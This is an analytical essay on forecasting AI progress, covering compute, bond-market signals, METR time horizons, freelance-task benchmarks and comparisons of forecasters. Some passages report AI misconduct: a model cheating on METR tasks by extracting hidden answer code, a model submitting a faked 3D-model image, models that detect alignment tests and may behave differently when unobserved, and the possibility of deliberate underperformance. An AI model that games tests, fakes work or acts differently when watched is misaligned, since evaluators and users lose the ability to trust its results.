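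Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records for ability, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets a company train an equally good model with less computing power. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power the company's models needed, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

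A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million. That assumes a chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, in which case the run takes about 70 million chip-hours. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so the run would account for less than 2 percent of that quarter's bill. The rest went to serving customers, running experiments and training other models.

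How a company uses its computing power also matters. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences mean little. But reinforcement learning clearly added a lot of ability that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

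Money still matters because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, and McCandlish describes it as an important foundation for AI research. But the relationship between spending and progress is likely to change as AI does more of that research. McCandlish expects progress could speed up even if training runs don't get much larger. A much more capable model that needed no new data center could then surprise a forecaster who watches only construction plans.

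### Reading expectations from interest rates

Data center plans come from a small number of companies, but bond prices reflect the decisions of millions of savers and investors. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that these prices can show whether markets expect AI to transform the economy. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information.)

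Their argument starts from a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*.

Here *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in thirty years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone before they can spend the money. Borrowers must then offer them more interest, so either belief should raise long-term real interest rates. Rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, and they concluded that markets did not expect either outcome within about thirty years.

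The method's great advantage is that investors lose money when they are wrong. It also doesn't depend on what AI companies say. But it is much better at ruling out near-certainty than at detecting a moderate probability.

If *ρ* is 1 percent and *γ* is 1, ordinary growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. If an AI boom instead left growth at 2 percent for twenty years and then raised it to 20 percent for ten, growth would average 8 percent over the thirty years. The thirty-year real rate would then be 9 percent if everyone were certain of the boom.

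If investors give the boom a 10 percent chance, the interest rate rises by less than a tenth of the difference between the rates with and without the boom. With continuous compounding, a bond that pays $100 in thirty years is worth $40.66 without the boom and $6.72 with it. Its price is therefore 0.9 × $40.66 + 0.1 × $6.72, or $37.27, which corresponds to a rate of 3.3 percent. The 10 percent chance adds only 0.3 percentage points, and ordinary news about government borrowing or central banks can easily move rates that much. Even a 50 percent chance adds only 1.8 points.

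Critics also doubt that investors who expected a transformation could push prices to the right level. These investors would have to bet against long-term bonds and might lose money for years before being proved right. If they expected human extinction, they could never collect on the bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that such people could still gain by borrowing now and spending the money while they can. But few banks would lend a household enough to affect the bond market, and a wealthy fund manager may not want to spend much more.

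Savers may also react differently from the typical person in the equation. A worker who expects AI to take their job has a reason to save more, even if the economy is about to boom, and extra saving pushes interest rates down. Companies that borrow to build data centers push rates up today, whether or not their agents succeed.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. They would be expected to rise if each release had convinced investors that a boom or a catastrophe was more likely. In a simple version of the theory, the fall means that investors lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes were less likely. It seems implausible that better models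 made investors expect slower growth. The releases may have reassured them about the extremes, or other news in those weeks may have moved the yields, since the sample is small.

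## Capability tests as predictors of autonomous work

Capability tests directly measure what AI can do, whereas share prices and bond yields also depend on many other things. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR first published its trend in March 2025, so the trend can now be compared with later results.

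### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with full instructions and a success criterion that a computer can check. It pays skilled people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They earn extra for speed or success, and fail a task if they give up, submit a wrong answer or take more than eight hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re.

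METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.

Next, the model attempts every task six times, using tools such as a command line. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes people a time *t*:

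P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*)^*b*).

Here *T* is the 50 percent time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *T*, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *T* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore half an hour.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

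METR times people who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for an employee who knows the code.

### The trend and its record

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic later put that model's horizon at about an hour and a half. The paper noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. If the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

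In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on November 20. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

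The table extends the two published trends to November 2026 and compares them with a work week of 40 hours.

| Starting value | Doubling time | Predicted for November 2026 | Measured / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 50 minutes | 7 months | 6.7 hours | 6.0 |
| o3, April 2025: 110 minutes | 7 months | 12 hours | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: about 5 hours | 4.3 months | 35 hours | 1.2 |

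The original trend was much too slow. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have reached 40 hours in May 2028, 39 months after that model's release. Models reached 40 hours in 21 months, a delay ratio of about 0.5. Starting from o3, the ratio is about 0.6. Promises about driverless cars erred in the opposite direction, with ratios of 2 to 4. Even Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and allowed for some acceleration, expected only 24 hours by the end of 2026.

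The faster trend predicted well over the ten months after METR published it. Ten months is a short test, though, and the choice of trend was not obvious in advance, because it is usually sensible to trust six years of data over two.

The latest time-horizon estimates are much less certain than the early ones. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The test collection had few long tasks, and the model could do most of them. In May, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but the times people would take on them are estimates, so "a work week" is a rough figure.

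*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including uncertainty from failed attempts that METR had left out. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's estimate of the growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons' length, unless the people it hired for the harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

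Some doublings of the time horizon seem easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy range shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain part of the speed-up that Kwa and colleagues noticed. The easy range can't explain the growth from 50 minutes to 40 hours since then.

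### From half the time to almost always

No company would let an agent send payments unsupervised if it got half of them wrong. The length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time is shorter than its 50 percent horizon. The gap was about two doublings in METR's original data, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). At seven months per doubling, models would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80 percent of the time in about 14 months. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, this would take about seven months.

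Even 80 percent is low for work that nobody checks. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. A simple model gives a rough idea of it. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, so that its chance of success halves over each additional 50 percent horizon, like a radioactive substance with a half-life. Its success rate is then 0.5^(*t*/*T*). For a model with a horizon of 40 hours, this gives:

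| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

METR's logistic curve gives a similar answer for 99 percent, 24 minutes, if *b* is 1.

The numbers fall so quickly because errors compound over a long task. If a 40-hour task consists of 200 steps, each taking a human 12 minutes, an agent that finishes it half the time can make at most one fatal mistake per 290 steps. To finish it 99 percent of the time, the agent can make at most one per 20,000 steps, so it has to be 69 times as reliable.

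An agent can complete longer tasks partly by correcting its own mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake once in 100 steps and never notices will complete a 200-step task 13 percent of the time, but if it corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, it will complete the task 82 percent of the time. Kwa and colleagues list greater reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main causes of longer time horizons.

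A 69-fold improvement is about six doublings. If horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will complete today's 40-hour test tasks 99 percent of the time in about 22 months. This is a guess about test tasks, and nobody has measured whether the trend at 99 percent matches the trend at 50 percent. But if it is right, models could pass a test almost two years before they perform dependably on it, not counting the time regulators and customers take to review the results.

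The wait could be shorter for some jobs. GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks near its horizon, which doesn't fit a model of random mistakes. If a company can identify which of its tasks are like these, it can hand them over to the model long before the average success rate reaches 99 percent. Repeated attempts won't help with tasks the model always fails.

### Tasks a computer can grade

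METR needs tasks that a computer can score, because a single model makes over a thousand attempts. These tasks leave out much of what makes office work hard, such as talking to colleagues or deciding what a vague request means. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half the code changes that passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, for poor quality or broken conventions.

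Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, so the tests that are easiest to grade cover the work that models have practiced most. METR's November update includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

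Automatic scoring can also reward cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as failures.

Companies' own records show a large gap between test tasks and daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons that outsiders estimated by converting models' scores on a general ability index to METR's scale. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizon for the best model on September 1 was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal research work and 9 minutes for Google's.

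Part of this gap comes from the conversion. If the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of 40 hours, METR's own November result implies about 10 hours, which is 50 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times. Naam also gets smaller ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, by comparing the same models on both scales. Critics have objected that researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks, which a test designer would remove, but such tasks are part of real work and an unsupervised agent has to recognize them.

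### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that people have already been paid to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI.

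An agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver finished work. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reports that the evaluators agree 94.4 percent of the time.

| Agent or model | Tested by | Automation rate |
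|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early to mid-2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

These numbers come from a Chinese report on the July update, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, but even if it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 percent.

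A model's time horizon is a poor predictor of its success at other kinds of work, as Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Its time horizon on METR's tasks was 12 hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people that long. But it completed only about 4 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though half of those projects took people 11.5 hours or less. This is probably mainly because many of the projects involve design, sound or video, while METR's tasks are mostly programming. 新智元 reports that the usual link between a task's length and its difficulty for AI doesn't hold in the index.

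The best score still rose more than sixfold in about eight months. Some of the increase came from a better setup around the models. In July, a second agent played the role of a demanding client, opening the files and returning the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. A company could use the same methods, so the increase is real, but it overstates how much the models alone improved.

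The July update also tested whether an AI could replace the human evaluators. The AI evaluator overestimated Opus 4.8's success rate by a factor of about 2.5. Out of 100 projects, it would have approved about 21 when people would accept 8, so at most 40 percent of the approved work would satisfy a client. GPT-5.5 once submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and an evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the model. A business that uses an agent for this kind of work therefore still has to pay a person to inspect every result.

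Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on the index rise. But they point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. The freelancer also has to find clients and work out what they want.

Epoch AI has tried to include more of this context by testing models on its own employees' tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A month later, Kelly Hong tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2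 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A report that meets two thirds of the criteria may save its author time, but someone still has to find and fix the rest.

### A trial with experienced programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI made programmers faster at their normal work. Sixteen experienced developers from large open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time.

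The best models' horizons at the time were between 50 minutes and two hours, so their test scores suggested they could do many tasks of this length alone. However, the developers knew their projects well, while METR's horizons compare AI with people who don't. The developers' code also had to meet the standards of a mature project, which tests may not measure. The trial concerned people working with AI, so it is only weak evidence about agents working alone. But if developers lose time using and correcting an AI, they are unlikely to stop checking its work.

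METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group of 57 developers, who did over 800 tasks. Returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new ones 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those may be the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger. METR thinks AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in birchtree.me's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

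The refusals may be better evidence than the measured times. A developer who turns down paid work to avoid programming without AI gives up money, which a developer who only praises AI in a survey does not. But developers have misjudged their own speed before, and some may refuse simply because they find the work more pleasant with AI.

A newer experiment avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a model released about four months later. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR's time horizons roughly double in four months, so the gain in real work here was close to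 the gain in test scores. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and a computer can measure success on that task exactly.

### Models that suspect a test

A test is also less useful if a model recognizes it and behaves differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, describes a test of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal the test.

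If a model causes no harm in 1,000 test sessions, its rate of harmful behavior in similar sessions is below about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. But if it suspects a test in 960 of those sessions and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, where its rate of harmful behavior could be as high as 7 percent. This is the worst case, because a model may suspect a test and still act as it normally would. Testers can't easily tell which is happening, and running more sessions of the same kind reduces the uncertainty only slowly.

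A model's suspicion that it is being tested probably distorts measurements of its ability less than measurements of its behavior. A model trained to solve problems will usually try to solve them whether or not it suspects a test. A model that deliberately does badly, for example to avoid restrictions, would be the exception, and its score would understate its ability. To decide whether an agent may act without approval, a company or regulator needs to know both how able the agent is and how it behaves when nobody is watching.

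OpenAI therefore also monitors its models during training and internal use. When the company monitors real use, the model has no test to detect, but the company has to deploy the model before it can learn anything this way.

### Who runs the tests

Academic researchers have little reason to favor a particular company, but their results are often out of date. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizons a year ago were about a tenth of today's. METR's first developer trial used tools from early 2025, and in 2026 people were still citing the slowdown it found as if it applied to current models. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes the scores as "in the low single-digit percentages", although the best had reached 16 percent by July. Readers should check which model a study used before looking at its result.

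Companies can test a model months before anyone else, but they choose what to publish. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks. By chance alone, its model will score higher on about ten, and the company can publish only those. Results that make a company's product look worse are more credible, which is a reason to take OpenAI's and Google's short internal horizons seriously. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

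Independent evaluators such as METR avoid some of this bias but depend on the companies for access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also by METR, lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it.

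METR also has limited capacity. Measuring a time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. It publishes a horizon only after a model is public, so its chart excludes unreleased models that companies already use internally. Outdated papers and missing models make AI look less able than it is, selective publication and cheating make it look more able, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

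### Which events tests predict

Tests predict future ability well when the future tasks resemble those in the test. Predicting ability at other kinds of work requires separate tests, as the freelance projects show.

Companies start selling agents before those agents get high test scores, so a high score is a poor guide to when sales will begin. OpenAI launched Operator when its model still failed most of the tasks in OSWorld, and Anthropic launched Claude Code in the month it released a model with a 50-minute horizon. A forecaster who expected companies to wait for reliable agents would have predicted both launches much too late.

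Widespread use has followed test scores most closely in programming, where users can check an agent's work by running the code, much as METR does. Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest time horizon METR had measured up to then.

Test scores are least useful for predicting whether an AI system will be allowed to act without approval. Doctors kept supervising Doctronic's system for months after its near-perfect result in an early test. A low score is more informative than a high one, since few customers or regulators would stop checking an agent that often fails even on well-defined tasks.

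A test predicts autonomous work much better when the people who grant permission for that work have set the required score in advance. Utah did this for the acne pilot, in which the AI must reach that score on real patients. Even then, a regulator can change the requirements, as Utah did during Doctronic's pilot.

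## How company leaders, AI researchers and professional forecasters compare

Benchmarks are also useful for comparing forecasters. When several people predict the best score on the same test by the same date, anyone can check later who came closest. Since 2021, AI researchers and professional forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on these tests. Company leaders are harder to compare with them because they seldom answer the same questions.

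### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about disasters and many smaller events, and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and climate. Others were superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, later published a follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, on the 38 of 172 questions that have known outcomes. The table gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results that occurred.

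| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave each result roughly two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Faster progress in language models would raise all four scores at once, so the results are closer to one observation than to four. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, which greatly overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent.

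Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. People who work on a technology may simply expect more from it, which would make their forecasts more accurate only when it advances quickly.

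Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did no better than the algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such an algorithm.

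Which of the two groups predicts AI progress more accurately also varies from one contest to another. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, began running contests to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress, and experts underestimated it even more.

### A survey of 421 people about 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

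| Measure, end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: ordinary computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
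| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for Cybench, but some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had already passed by the end of 2024.

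Revenue was almost twice the forecast. The survey's starting figure was months out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so even with the right starting figure they would have predicted at most about $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Seven people who answered the same question on a forecasting site did no better (Metaculus, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues*, 2024). Their median forecast was $15.7 billion, and the outcome was just above the range to which they gave a 50 percent chance.

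The survey also included OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models are. One of these, the rating for model autonomy, concerns abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. The median respondent gave a 65 percent chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from low to medium, and it did. A higher rating may be a reason to watch a model more closely, and does not give it permission to work unsupervised.

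Respondents also gave a 60 percent chance to a higher cybersecurity rating and a 30 percent chance to a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both ratings rose. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is (0.12 + 0.16 + 0.49) / 3, or 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but respondents were clearly better at predicting benchmark scores than at predicting what OpenAI would conclude about its models.

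### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest continuing comparison of this kind. Researchers designed it to replace vague claims with forecasts they can score, and it offers prizes for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP's first three surveys of 339 experts, who include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

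Experts generally expected faster progress than the public and slightly faster progress than superforecasters. The median expert predicted a FrontierMath score of 75 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50 percent. The best model passed both figures in 2026.

Of LEAP's questions, the one about driverless taxis comes closest to measuring autonomous deployment. Driverless taxis provided 0.27 percent of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. For the end of 2030, the median expert predicted 20 percent, the public 12 percent and superforecasters 8 percent. The share would have to multiply by about 2.1 each year for six years to reach 20 percent, or by about 1.8 to reach 8 percent. Waymo's weekly rides are now about 1.7 times their 2025 average, an increase that took almost a year and a half. Other companies will add rides, but the superforecasters may still be the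 closest.

Superforecasters have not always expected the slowest AI progress, either. In early 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, in 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling this "bullish", because many of the superforecasters thought that the benchmark favored AI and that an early win would mean little. Good Judgment has an interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions. By July, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark's tournament leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

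The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions, made in April and May 2026, of METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters expected a horizon of eight hours by 2028, and experts expected it by 2030. METR's November results imply that models have probably reached eight hours already.

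### Todd's scorecard

Only one of these comparisons also ranks company leaders. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He found that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but "only a little". His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

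| Forecast | Made by | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours in April |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
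| AI solves an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems | over 1,000 AI researchers | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast, from a survey in December 2024, was the furthest off. The median researcher expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey, for a delay ratio of 0.06. LEAP's experts had given AI a 20 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2030. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

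Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published this scenario, in which AI very rapidly takes over AI research. Todd cites its writers' own estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, which corresponds to delay ratios of 1.1 to 1.4. In February 2026 they had put the pace at about 65 percent, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. A single percentage also averages out errors in both directions. The scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, but Anthropic had about $65 billion. If revenue was ahead of the scenario while the overall pace was behind, other parts must have been further behind than the average.

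### How far to trust the ranking

The leaders' ranking is the least certain part of the scorecard. LEAP's panelists gave numbers for fixed dates, while the leaders made remarks in interviews, which a scorer has to select and interpret. The leaders also disagree, so averaging their forecasts reveals little about what each of them expects. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk as saying in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AI with all human cognitive abilities might be five to ten years away.

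Calling the leaders "only a little" too optimistic is also generous. An event predicted to take six months that takes six to 18 has a delay ratio between 1 and 3, which overlaps with the ratios of 2 to 4 for driverless cars. The delays look small because the deadlines were short. Todd's rule fits Amodei's prediction about AI-written code fairly well, but it is unclear how to apply it to longer forecasts. Anthropic predicted about two years in advance that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. If leaders' predictions typically come true up to a year late, it should arrive by early 2028, but if they typically take up to three times as long as predicted, it could take until 2031.

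People who expected rapid progress also had an unusual advantage in this period. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, even though the fast trend continued. If progress had slowed, the company leaders would have looked reckless compared with the same forecasters.

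One could also object that benchmarks dominate the scorecard, while autonomy depends on how people use AI. Leaders have admitted to being wrong about use. In August 2026 Sam Altman said that changing people's behavior "is much harder than the tech nerds realize" (Wright 2026, *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time Before AI Goes Mainstream*). Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. But forecasters also underestimated revenue and AI's share of work tasks, so the scorecard's main finding does not depend entirely on benchmarks. The scorecard contains almost nothing, however, about how often AI acts without approval.

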